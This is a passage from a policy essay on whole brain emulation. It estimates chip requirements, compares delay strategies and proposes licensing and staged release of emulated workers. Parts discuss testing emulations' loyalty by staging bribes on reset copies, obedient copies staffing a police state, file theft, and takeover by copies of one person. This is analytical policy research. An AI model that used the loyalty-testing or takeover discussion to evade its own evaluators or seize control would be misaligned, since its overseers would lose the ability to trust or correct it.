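where C is the world's stock of suitable chips, f the share of them available for emulations, k the number of chips needed to run one emulation at human speed, and v the speed at which the emulations run, counted in multiples of human speed. Delay makes C larger. It probably makes k smaller too, because programmers go on finding economies.

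### A worked example

A 2026 estimate puts k at about 20,000 H100-equivalents, a unit analysts use to count AI hardware, based on an Nvidia chip. The estimate assumes fairly realistic neurons, each divided into five compartments. Memory is the limiting factor because the computer has to hold the state of every synapse, whether or not it is active. The 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated gives a similar result, since it would fill the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

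The same estimate puts the world's stock of AI chips at 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. At 20,000 per emulation, that is enough to run 2,000 emulations at the first date and 5,000 at the second. If everything else needed for emulation were ready now, a one-year delay would multiply the possible starting population by 2.5.

| Chips per emulation | Room at end of 2026 | Room at end of 2027 |
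|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (before any economies in the software) | 200 | 500 |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 20,000 (central estimate) | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 (if engineers could compress an emulation a thousandfold) | 2 million | 5 million |

The last row is speculative because it applies only if the brain's useful work needs about a thousandth of the computing of a detailed biological simulation. Nobody knows whether an emulation compressed that far would still behave like the person. Each row shows the same 2.5-fold increase, because the number of chips per emulation cancels out of the ratio. But the populations vary by a factor of ten thousand, so the increase would be noticeable in labour markets if it were from 2 million to 5 million emulations, but hardly at all if it were from 2,000 to 5,000.

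The chip stocks are projections from the AI 2027 forecast, which extrapolated from production capacity at the chipmaker TSMC and from trends in chip efficiency. An error in the stock changes the estimated number of emulations proportionally, so a quarter fewer chips means a quarter fewer emulations. Counts of H100-equivalents also usually measure arithmetic speed. If newer chips gain speed faster than memory, the world can run fewer emulations than the count suggests.

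For longer delays, the growth rate matters much more than the starting stock. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold every year, a five-year delay would raise 2,000 emulations to about 195,000. If it doubled every two years instead, the same delay would raise them to about 11,000. The faster rate is very hard to sustain, because making and running more chips requires more factories and power stations.

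These figures also assume that emulations use every AI chip in the world. One percent of the chips could run 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and 50 a year later.

Money is currently a tighter limit than chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, or about $350 million a year. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. An emulation of Hanson's contract lawyer would cost more to run than she could earn, so no lender would finance even one copy. The running cost would have to fall about 200-fold before she could compete, which would take about fifteen years if it halved every two years.

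On these assumptions, if the first emulation appeared tomorrow, emulations would be too expensive to employ for perhaps fifteen years. Legislators could use that time to observe a few real emulations and write rules without rushing. If scanning or modelling delayed the first emulation until 2041, that period would disappear, because emulations would compete with human workers from the start.

An overhang of today's chips would produce more emulations but not much faster ones. In the 2026 estimate, the computer updates every neuron once per tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the calculation for each update takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each update, which leaves some time to exchange messages. At ten times human speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone requires. Better chips and connections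 would raise this speed limit, and a delay would also allow time to develop them.

### When computing is the last to arrive

Emulation starts most gradually if computing is the last technology to mature, and Hanson and Sandberg both treat this case as the least alarming. In his Overcoming Bias post on hurrying or delaying emulation, Hanson calls the transition least disruptive in this case and most disruptive when cell modelling matures last.

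The first human emulations would probably run too slowly to be useful. An emulation at a hundredth of human speed needs roughly a hundredth of the processing power, though not a hundredth of the memory, and a laboratory might well make one just to show it could. Small brains need smaller computers, so working emulations of animals would come even earlier. V, the year of a persuasive demonstration, would therefore fall well before T, and legislators would gain that time without anyone imposing a delay.

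### When scanning is the last to arrive

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, the cell models work and chips are plentiful, but nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain well enough. There would still be a good deal of warning, because emulated animals could already be running and a human scan would be hard to hide. One plan would swell the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes could resolve synapses. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, as many workers as a large factory.

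Once emulation succeeds, one scan is enough to fill all the available chips, so a very large population could descend from very few people. Hanson argued in 1994 that delay would make this problem worse. If creating an emulation from a brain costs much more than copying an existing one, people who were scanned early have a lasting advantage, because they have more experience and employers already know what they can do. Computers keep improving during a political delay, so copies become cheaper and faster and the advantage grows. He imagined billions of copies of the first few dozen people filling almost every kind of job.

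Rough figures support him. Suppose a scan costs a billion dollars, about as much as running one emulation for three years at today's prices. If computing became a thousand times cheaper and scanning costs stayed the same, a billion dollars would run one emulation for about 3,000 years. An employer who needed another worker would have little reason to scan somebody new.

Hanson concluded that delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal, and that it might be better to hurry. He added in a footnote that delay would have the opposite effect on nanotechnology (machines that assemble objects atom by atom), because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and the new machines would be a smaller advance over it. His argument against delay therefore applies to emulation specifically, because computing capacity would build up during the delay and emulations could use it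 at once.

His remedy for inequality works only if scanning gets cheap enough for many people to afford it. If a crash programme scanned only twelve billionaires, the outcome would still be very unequal, even though scanning had come early.

### When cell modelling is the last to arrive

If brain modelling is the last technology to mature, laboratories will already have stored scans of human brains, and chips will be plentiful. Researchers will still need to learn how neurons respond and how their connections change before they can make the scans behave like people. Most differences between people probably lie in the wiring, so once researchers had worked out the rules for one human brain, they could apply them, perhaps with adjustments, to every scan on file. A single advance could therefore make it possible to emulate everyone whose brain had been scanned.

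Sandberg expects little warning in such a world, because the breakthrough might come after a long period in which the public saw no progress and stopped paying attention. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, likewise questions Bostrom's view that emulation would bring a slower transition than AI, and notes an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

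However, modelling may improve by degrees. Researchers would probably get an emulation to react sensibly for a few seconds or minutes before they got one to form memories, and later versions might remember things but have the wrong moods. The public would see these failures and could take warning from them. Gradual progress in modelling would do less to make the economic change gradual, because employers would have little use for emulations that can't learn. Most of the demand for copies would therefore arrive with the last part of the model.

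In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) agree with Hanson that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. But they also suggest, in apparent conflict with Hanson's ranking, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They call this second prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

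The most natural reading seems to be that a larger initial population helps by including many different people among the first emulations. This eases the conflict with Hanson, who seems to want to avoid a large initial population. A thousand emulations of different people are less likely to be dominated by one person's values than a thousand copies of one person. If scanning came first, brain modelling second and computing last, early scanning would reduce this concentration and scarce computers would make the transition less sudden. However, computing is already well ahead of the other two.

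### Which input is likely to be last

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate this by generating 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario used a randomly chosen level of biological detail that a faithful emulation might need and a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars. A curve fitted to past computing performance per dollar then gave the year in which that budget would buy a large enough computer. Serious scanning research began at a random date within thirty years and typically took about ten more. Work on turning scans into running models began at the same time, but its duration varied much more, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate progress on a problem whose nature nobody yet understood. The emulation arrived once the computer, the scanning and the modelling were all ready.

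Sandberg ran the model with different histories of computing, and the answer changed considerably.

| Computing data | Median arrival, if it ever arrives | Computing last | Scanning last | Modelling last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's, levelling off | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Nordhaus's, levelling off | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | usually | seldom | seldom |

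The exponential version puts emulation later because the fitted line follows the long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. In the levelling-off versions, computing performance per dollar stops improving for good, and it never becomes good enough for emulation in 20 percent of scenarios with the first set of data and 51 percent with the second. It is hard to see why artificial computing should stay more expensive than brains forever in an economy that keeps growing.

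The model also estimates how many emulations a million dollars would buy when the technology arrives. Sandberg takes a million dollars each as roughly the price at which emulations start to compete with humans. When computing came last, the number was by construction between a thousandth and one. When scanning or modelling came last, most results were below a thousand, but a quarter reached several billion or more. These very high results come from cases in which the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes after chips have been cheap for decades. Sandberg questions how much weight they deserve, and describes the exercise as little more than a combination of his own guesses.

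Sandberg made those guesses in 2014, and hardware has improved since. At $40,000 an hour, a billion dollars would now run one emulation for almost three years. If the 20,000-chip estimate is about right, computing is already sufficient for a project at the top of his budget range, and either scanning or modelling will be the last technology to be ready. Computing could become the bottleneck again if a faithful emulation needs far more biological detail. In his results, emulation was unlikely ever to be feasible if it required something like simulating individual proteins.

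Scanning has improved lately. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes methods that make it much easier to trace neurons with light microscopes, including protein barcodes from the nonprofit E11 Bio that give each cell its own colour. Google's PATHFINDER software can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At this rate, a cubic millimetre would take nearly 15,000 hours and a human brain about 18 billion, but engineers understand the task and can divide it among more machines.

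To model learning, researchers need the rules by which synapses change over days. To find these rules, they may have to grow neurons, stimulate them in a known way, and then destroy them to measure the result. A million such experiments might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but it isn't clear how many are necessary. Brain modelling therefore looks more likely than scanning to be the last technology to arrive, which is the case Hanson considers most disruptive.

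### Slowing computing instead

Hanson's ranking implies that anyone who wants a gradual start should slow chip development and speed up neuroscience. Governments may be better able to slow chip development than it first appears. Bostrom's doubts about bans applied chiefly to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants, whereas advanced chips come from a few enormous plants.

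The main objection to slowing computing is the cost, since almost every industry uses computers. Bostrom thought in 2014 that faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance, partly because it would let small and careless projects build powerful AI. *Superintelligence 27* reports his suggestion that existing hardware might be good enough for many uses that improve public discussion. It also reports that Kenzi Amodei, who discussed the chapter, replied that someone in the 1800s could have been just as confident that the world had enough machines.

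Even a severe slowdown in computing would only limit how much the overhang grows. If the stock of chips grew by 50 percent a year instead of 150 percent, a five-year delay in scanning or modelling would still multiply the possible starting population by more than seven, compared with almost a hundred at the faster rate. The overhang would stop growing only if the stock of chips did, and no government is likely to halt that growth for so small a field.

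### Stopping only the final step

Legislators could allow all the research and forbid only running a human emulation. Medicine would still have its scans and disease models, and animal emulations could show what was coming. The delay would therefore fall between V and T, where lawmakers can use it.

The drawback of this plan is that everything else keeps advancing during the ban. A breach a year into the ban could draw on a year's worth more chips than a breach on the first day, and by then the scans, models and software might all be public. Bostrom's distinction between ozone and nanobots helps explain the danger. While an emulation needs 20,000 chips, a breach would be more like making illegal ozone-destroying chemicals, because the offender would need a large data centre and could run few copies. If an emulation needed only 20 chips, a breach would be more like releasing nanobots, because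 one stolen file could start a large population before anybody noticed.

Which step comes last also affects how easily inspectors could stop emulation. A ban on scanning whole human brains would be fairly easy to police, because a factory with thousands of microscopes is conspicuous. If the last step were finding a set of learning rules, it would be harder to control, since the rules might fit in a file small enough to email.

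### Capping the hardware available to emulations

A cap would limit f, the share of chips that emulations may use. A cap of one percent would cut the 2027 figure from 5,000 emulations to 50, and regulators could apply it whatever order the three technologies arrive in. They would need to limit chip-hours as well as the number of emulations, because one emulated lawyer running at five times human speed does as much work as five running at human speed.

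The share of the world's chips that emulations are allowed to use would have to shrink over time. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold every year and regulators wanted room for no more than 2,000 emulations at the start, emulations could use all the chips in 2026, one percent of them in 2031 and about a hundredth of one percent in 2036. By then, almost all chips would be outside that share, leaving many places to hide an illegal copy.

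A cap is the most promising of the three replies because it does not require anyone to slow progress in chips or neuroscience. But a cap is a rule about copying, and an agency able to enforce it would already have much of what governments were supposed to build during the delay. A cap is therefore of little help to a legislature that has done nothing, but it is a reason to build the agency early, starting with a record of who owns large computers.

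### When slowing scanning helps

Slowing scanning makes most sense late in the process, when the only thing missing is a scan of a whole human brain. In a hypothetical case, emulated mice already learn and remember, the cell models carry over to human tissue, and legislators who have seen the mice are drafting copying rules. A three-year pause on human scanning would then delay the first emulation by three years. If the stock of chips doubled every two years, the pause would raise the possible starting population from 2,000 to about 5,700. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the population could start at about 31,000. Either increase might be acceptable if the pause allowed time to set up an agency that could limit copies to a few hundred, but the pause would have made things worse if no agency existed by the end of it.

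No one yet has a model of any animal's brain cells that learns properly. If modelling is the last of the three technologies to be ready, slowing scanning now would not directly delay the first emulation. But fewer people would have been scanned by the time the models worked, so the emulated population would be copied from fewer originals. Slower scanning might also slow modelling, since Sandberg expects good scans to speed up neuroscience. The first emulation would then come later, when more chips were available to run copies of it. Slower brain research would also have other effects, including on AI, which borrows from it.

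Restrictions on scanning do the least harm if governments keep them short, apply them only to whole human brains and start them after animal emulations work. An open-ended slowdown starting in 2026 would give chips the most time to accumulate. For now, anyone who wants a gradual transition has better reason to fund research on how synapses change than to restrict scanning, so that the first emulations arrive while they are still too expensive to copy in large numbers.

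## Restricting the first emulations to a few licensed projects

If the first emulations each cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run, only governments and very large companies will be able to afford one. Making it a crime to create or run one without a licence would keep the number of owners small after the price fell. Work on scanning, cell models and animals could continue outside the licensed projects, so licensing need not delay the first emulation. It would lengthen the period between that emulation and mass copying, giving legislators more time to write copying rules.

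### How Britain licenses embryo research

Britain has licensed research on human embryos since August 1991, when the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* came into force. According to the UK government, no country had regulated fertility treatment and embryo research this way before. By then the first child conceived through in vitro fertilisation was thirteen, and seven years had passed since the Warnock committee, an official inquiry, published its report. A legislature that began a similar inquiry only after a mouse had been emulated, and worked at the same pace, would need at least seven years between the mouse and the first human emulation to have licensing in place.

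The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) confirm that it is still the regulator. The health secretary appoints its members. Nobody who has been a doctor, or has handled, commissioned or funded research on embryos, may chair it. Such people must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members, so they can inform decisions without controlling them. An emulation regulator would need a similar rule for neuroscientists and for anyone with a financial stake in hardware or in loans to emulations.

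Under HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022), a research licence covers named premises and a named person responsible for the work. HFEA staff may enter at any reasonable time to check equipment and records and observe the work. The laboratory must give every embryo a unique label, use it only for the project the donors agreed to, and report serious incidents. It must also stop the embryo's development at 14 days, or earlier if the primitive streak (the first trace of a body axis) appears. No licence can permit development beyond that point, and anyone who continues it risks up to ten years in prison. A laboratory that closes must pass its embryos and records to another licensed centre.

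The HFEA's licences last up to four years. According to its *How we regulate*, inspectors visit before a licence begins and at least every two years afterwards, sometimes without warning, and the public can read their reports. A committee can then add conditions, suspend the licence or revoke it.

Most of this would transfer easily to emulation, except for the problem of copying, which already arises in a mild form under British embryo law. Stem cells taken from an embryo can multiply indefinitely after the embryo itself has perished. Donors must therefore be told in advance that they will have no control over those cells, that the cells may be used in many projects, some of them commercial, and that the UK Stem Cell Bank may make them available to research groups at home or abroad. The British rules thus control each embryo closely but let the cell line circulate. That is acceptable for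 cells because they have no interests of their own, but someone who gave her brain to an emulation project on the same terms would be agreeing to the free circulation of people with her memories.

Regulators can also loosen the limits in a licence. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that in 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days because researchers might learn more about miscarriage and genetic conditions. A laboratory with permission for five copies would soon have good reasons to want ten. The embryo limit has nevertheless lasted for more than thirty years, perhaps partly because nobody earns much by breaking it. An extra copy of a skilled worker could earn a salary once running costs fell, so a limit on copies would come under much more pressure.

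### What an emulation licence would cover

Published proposals deal mainly with choosing whom to emulate. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, looked at how NASA picked its first astronauts and how the Human Genome Project recruited DNA donors. They would accept volunteers aged 21 to 65 from any country, but not people with serious brain injuries, dementia, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. They would also exclude the project's staff and their families, because they might feel pressure to volunteer and the rest of the staff could hardly stay objective about them.

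Feygin and colleagues propose a selection process that begins with wide advertising and a written application. Applicants who pass take personality tests, which are meant to be rather long and tedious so that the half-hearted drop out. The finalists then live with the research team for as long as the project can pay for it, so that the staff can see how they behave and the finalists have time to change their minds.

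The other terms in the table are mostly inferences, several of them from embryo licensing.

| Subject | Possible term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whose brain | Adult volunteers, excluding staff and their families | Feygin and colleagues |
| Consent | Full account of the risks; right to withdraw until the scan begins | Feygin and colleagues for the first part; the second adapts a rule of HFEA |
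| Number of copies | A limit on files and on chip-hours, with a label for every copy | Inferred; the labels adapt a rule of HFEA |
| Who holds the files | An independent custodian keeps the master file and releases copies to the project | Inferred, loosely from the UK Stem Cell Bank |
| Reports | Lifelong monitoring of each emulation; immediate notice of theft or harm | Feygin and colleagues for monitoring; the notices adapt a rule of HFEA |
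| End of the licence | Expiry after a few years; emulations move to another licensed project | Inferred from the rules of HFEA |

The limit has to include stored files as well as running emulations, because anyone with a computer large enough could start a stored one.

Consent is harder than the table suggests. An embryo donor can withdraw until researchers use the embryo, but a brain donor is dead by the end of the scan, and after that only the emulation can object. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would have to honour a contract the original person signed, and whether it would be ethical to shut down one that refused to keep working. They leave both questions open, but a licence would have to answer them. A cautious licence would let any emulation stop work and keep running at the project's expense.

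Feygin and colleagues also want lifelong support for the donor, whose most private memories would be open to strangers. Since scanning destroys the brain, much of that support would go to spouses and friends, who appear in those memories and may never have agreed to anything. The paper suggests asking for their informed consent too. Hanson suggests that many of the first emulations might come from cryonics patients (people frozen at death in the hope of later revival) if permission to dissect their brains were easier to get. The regulator would then be interpreting a form signed decades earlier.

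Ending a licence would be expensive. British laboratories must dispose of embryos when the legal storage period runs out, but a regulator that treated emulations as people could not have them disposed of when a licence ended. Running one emulation on today's hardware would cost an estimated $350 million a year, so keeping five going for ten years would cost $17.5 billion. A regulator could require that sum as a deposit before the first scan, which would keep the number of licences low.

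### Why a scan is hard to hide

A human brain makes about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and swelling, staining and imaging each block would take four or five days. Finishing in a year would require 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. On a 2026 estimate, it would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, mostly for microscope parts. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so the order alone would be conspicuous. Inspectors could also easily tell work on a human brain from work on a mouse brain by counting blocks, since a mouse brain makes only about 500.

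A project could attract less attention by working slowly. The job takes about 16,000 microscope-years, so 1,600 microscopes and one or two hundred people could finish it in a decade. Many research institutes employ that many people, but none would need that many microscopes for other work.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) includes estimates that, if correct, would make scanning much harder to police. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome thought a scan showing every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million, which hundreds of companies and many individuals could afford. Logan Collins of Washington University suggested that one suitably adapted beamline at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, could image a whole human brain in about a year, though he said images sharp enough for tracing neurons might take longer.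 A regulator would then have to spot one unusual booking at a large machine in a known location, which would be easy if the operators shared their records and very hard otherwise.

Inspectors might get an earlier sign from the donor. In the sequence Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers record activity in the living brain before dissecting it, so the donor would have to spend time in a laboratory with instruments in or around her head.

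All this gives a regulator a good chance of finding an unlicensed scan on its own territory. The regulator has no such power over a state that refuses to license anyone, and it needs a different kind of control once a legal scan has succeeded.

### What a thief would need

The raw images of one brain would fill about ten exabytes even after heavy compression, and storing them for a year at commercial rates would cost over $2 billion, so nobody is likely to steal them. But the finished emulation needs only the information extracted from the images, perhaps 3 petabytes, which would fit on a hundred of the largest hard drives.

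Stealing a 3-petabyte emulation file over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take four weeks, so a custodian who monitored outgoing traffic ought to notice. The thief would then need 20,000 chips to run the file, and anyone who had that many would at present find it cheaper to hire people than to run the emulation.

Neither obstacle is permanent. If engineers compressed an emulation a thousandfold, the file would fit on a single portable drive, transfer over the same connection in forty minutes, and run on twenty chips. A thief would not need the microscopes, the staff or the donor. The licensing system would still control new scans, but not copying, which it was created to control.

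Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the temptation to pirate emulations to be greater than with any software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business spending. Hanson imagines that a single lost copy could lead to millions of illicit copies in hidden places, tortured into working as slaves. He thinks emulations would become rather paranoid about theft, and that some might refuse to travel as data, preferring a physical body with a skull that destroys its contents if anyone breaks in.

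Encryption offers only limited protection. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, noted that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage. In practice nobody did, because such machines are less convenient. Data is usually encrypted in transit but unencrypted while a server processes it. A server would have to process a running emulation continuously, so on an ordinary server the emulation would always be exposed.

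Eckersley also discussed shutdown codes for armed drones that would need several people's keys to activate. A custodian could protect a master file in a similar way, for example by requiring any three of five officials to agree before a copy started. He warned that thieves could steal the keys too.

The number of licences affects the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each project has a 2 percent chance per year of losing a file. The chance that at least one of n projects loses one within t years is

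1 − 0.98ⁿᵗ

Over ten years, that is 18 percent for one project and 64 percent for five, because more projects would give thieves more places to try. Feygin and colleagues like the idea of more than one team because several projects could check one another's work and would be less likely to share the same mistakes.

### When openness is safer than secrecy

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the case for openness and the danger of emulation both depend on whether computers can be kept secure. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, presumably because every extra copy then needs hardware that somebody has agreed to provide. If processing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. On balance, they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

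That recommendation covers methods and code but not people's brain files, so a licence could sensibly require projects to publish their code and keep the files private. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the software that every emulation depends on. But an unlicensed project could use the published code too and would need only a brain file and enough chips, so the custodian and the scanning inspectors would matter even more.

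The main argument against secrecy is that it could concentrate power. Eckersley worried in 2015 that AI development inside large private companies might give power to a small group, and thought more openness could reduce that danger if its drawbacks were not too great. The worry is stronger for a licensed emulation project. Today, a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation however much he spends, but an emulation with a thousand times the resources could make a thousand times as many copies of itself, all sharing a goal and needing little management.

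Others want more caution about publishing. At the 2023 workshop, Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, stressed the need to keep technical insights confidential. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers would have to make partial emulations before whole ones, and that the partial ones would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. The post also doubts that small secret groups can solve problems as hard as AI safety on their own, which is a reason to doubt that a closed project would be both safe and successful.

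### Turning a lead into preparation time

Some people see a concentrated lead as the main attraction. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, points out that the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the next country. Suppose that a project had the same lead with emulations, and could run them a thousand times faster than people. Its researchers would then experience

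4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

before a rival caught up, and could spend them designing careful safety measures for AI. A hundredfold speed-up would give 400 years.

Salamon's condition that "there's in fact a lot of hardware" is very demanding. An emulation running on 20,000 of today's chips would reach five to ten times human speed at best. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give it twenty years of working time, which is enough for useful research but hardly enough to build a new civilisation.

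Running one emulation a thousand times faster than a person would take at least 200 times as much computing as running it five times faster. It would need at least 4 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's projected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, and this assumes engineers could make that many chips work together at that speed. A team of a hundred such emulations would need ten times that stock. Running the team for four years would cost about $28 trillion at $2 per chip-hour.

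Chips may eventually become good enough and cheap enough for this. But the hardware that ran a hundred emulations at a thousand times human speed could instead run 20,000 at five times human speed and do the work of 100,000 people. Salamon's long lead therefore requires a large hardware overhang, the condition that makes mass copying sudden. Feygin and colleagues instead want the first emulations to come as early as possible, while scarce computing power still naturally limits copying. Legislators therefore cannot plan on both a gradual start and thousands of subjective years of preparation.

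Even with the hardware, much of the preparation would not speed up. Emulated researchers could think and write a thousand times faster, but laboratory animals would grow at the usual rate, and a parliament that took four years to pass a bill would use up the entire lead. Hanson suggests that emulations could go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, so the project might have to restart researchers from old backups and give them their predecessors' notes.

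Theft would also shorten the lead. If a rival with similar hardware stole a file after six months, the project would have had 500 subjective years instead of 4,000. The American lead over the Soviet Union was shorter than it might have been because Soviet spies worked inside the bomb project.

Salamon does not claim that the period would be stable, and she mentions that copies of one person might take over economically or by hacking. Her argument is most convincing to someone who already trusts the people in the lead.

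### Selecting the first emulations for good character

Shulman's 2010 paper proposes making the first emulations trustworthy through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He expects evolutionary competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will accept deletion for the sake of the group. Such groups could become very powerful, so he wants the first ones to be copied from benevolent people.

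Feygin and colleagues want to emulate someone friendly, charitable and averse to conflict, who has long been content with life and has little interest in power. They would prefer to emulate several people from different cultures at once, and suggest a team of AI safety researchers, who could watch for any one emulation going wrong.

Researchers could test an emulation far more thoroughly than a human candidate. They could save its state, offer a copy a bribe or stage some other situation, and see what it did. They could then return to the saved state and try another test. The copy would not remember earlier tests, so it could not learn to recognise them. Researchers could also inspect the software directly while the copy was deciding. Shulman thinks these methods could give a clear picture of an emulation's loyalties. To stop those loyalties drifting, each copy would work for a short time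 and then be replaced by a fresh copy of the same tested state.

Such tests could not rule out rare bad behaviour. If an emulation behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its rate of bad behaviour in similar situations could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Among a million copies, that rate would mean 3,000 betrayals. The tests would also cover only temptations that the testers had thought of, and power over millions of people is hard to stage. Running them would mean deceiving and deleting a thousand copies of someone chosen for her kindness. At $40,000 an hour, a thousand eight-hour tests would cost $320 million, so thorough testing, too, would have to wait for cheaper hardware.

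In *Shulman On Superorgs*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to Shulman, Hanson doubts that anyone could find and remove differences in values at low cost as copies adapted to different work. Keeping every copy close to one tested state would avoid drift, but there may be no easy way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned back into one mind, and a project that relied on a single version would innovate less. He adds that evolution has already made people fairly loyal members of teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. For most purposes, he thinks, property rights and contracts would secure cooperation at lower cost.

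These objections apply more to an economy of superorganisms than to a small licensed project, which could tolerate a few years of inefficiency. The more serious problem for licensing is that the same tests can select for obedience. Shulman acknowledges that a ruler could copy one saved state to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, with perhaps one watcher for every other resident. Fresh copies would keep replacing the old ones, so no officer would develop doubts. He thinks these copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. The outcome would depend heavily on who designed the tests, which under licensing would be the licence holder unless the law gave the job to someone else.

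Having one body choose the volunteers, another test the emulations and a third hold the files would reduce the danger, with a limit on copies low enough to keep any of them from assembling a police force. Eckersley listed dangerous personalities gaining power through emulation as a separate risk. Personality tests might catch some of these people, but they would do little about an ordinary person whose employer owned all her copies.

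### The advantage of the first people scanned

Hanson predicted that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill nearly every kind of job, assuming that scanning would be expensive or computing very cheap. A licensing system would create the same shortage of people to copy by law. If a licensed project ran its emulations at five times human speed for five years, each would have 25 more years of experience when the licence ended and mass copying began than when it was scanned. Anyone scanned later would be competing with workers whose records employers knew and whose characters regulators had already tested.

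Even if the people chosen were kind and capable, an economy made up largely of copies of two dozen of them would still exclude nearly everyone else's values and skills. A weakness in one of them, repeated in all her copies, could do enormous damage.

A law could limit each person's share of the emulated population. If no one could supply more than 1 percent of running emulations, the population would need at least 100 originals. A law could also forbid commercial copying of the licensed originals until that many people had been scanned. This would take away much of investors' reward for going first, so governments might have to pay for the early projects.

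A facility with 16,000 microscopes, scanning one brain a year, would take a century to supply 100 originals. Ten facilities could do it in ten years, but each would need staff and regulatory oversight, and each would hold files worth stealing. Cheaper scanning would allow more people to be scanned sooner, but it would also make an unlicensed scan easier to hide.

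## Releasing emulated workers into the economy in stages

A licence determines who may create and run emulations. Once an emulation's work is worth more than its running cost, legislators also have to decide how many emulations may take jobs, and how soon. Under a staged release, the number allowed to work would rise only as a public body confirmed that set conditions had been met.

A staged release caps the number of copies, and the government says in advance what would lead it to raise the cap. This tells investors what they are waiting for and gives officials a list of things to build. A ban, by contrast, has no plan for a later release, and a permanent quota keeps the same cap whatever regulators learn. A tax on copies sets no cap, so anyone willing to pay it can make as many copies as they like.

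### An illustrative schedule

The numbers in the schedule below are invented for illustration. A copy running at five times human speed would count as five workers.

| Stage | Who may work | What must be shown before it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | A few emulations in licensed projects, none in paid work | Licensing is in force |
| Capped workforce | Up to 1,000 emulations, in any trade | A statute settles the legal status of copies; a register accounts for every file and running copy |
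| Selected trades | Up to 100,000 emulations, with the extra places confined to a few trades | Inspectors reliably find hidden test programs; the regulator has refused an application and the refusal stood |
| General release | Any trade, with total numbers growing by at most 10 percent a month | The countries that hold most of the world's large computers recognise one another's registers and rulings |

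The first cap would hardly matter on today's hardware, because running 1,000 emulations would take about half the world's AI chips. It would start to limit the number of emulations only after running costs had fallen a long way.

Opening a few trades to emulated workers early would let economists compare wages there with wages in similar trades that stayed closed. The comparison would be rough because the boundaries between trades are vague. For example, a firm could register an emulation as a translator but use her to draft contracts.

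Stages are also hard to reverse. If a country released 100,000 emulated workers and turned out to need only 1,000, a government unwilling to delete the other 99,000 might have to pay for their upkeep. That would come to $990 million a year if each cost $10,000 a year to run. Each stage therefore has to be one the country could accept permanently.

### What regulators can test beforehand

Legal status is the condition people have worked on least. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what such rights could look like. Human law is a poor template because anyone with a saved file can restart an emulation. The paper therefore suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. It also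 suggests that sentient digital minds should be able to refuse tasks for good reasons. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

The statute would at least have to determine who pays a copy's debts and who is punished for her crimes. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law could hold every copy responsible for what any one of them did. If the punishment was a fine, copies could buy insurance against one another's mistakes. He thought this workable, though perhaps not the best rule. Lawyers could test such rules now in mock courts. They could try the case of a woman who plans a fraud, copies herself an hour later and then carries it out, to see whether the draft statute makes the copy's liability clear, though nobody can find out in advance whether emulations would accept the result.

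An agency could practise keeping a register by recording who owns large computers. If it can't identify who controls each cluster of 20,000 chips in the country, it has little chance of identifying which clusters hold emulations.

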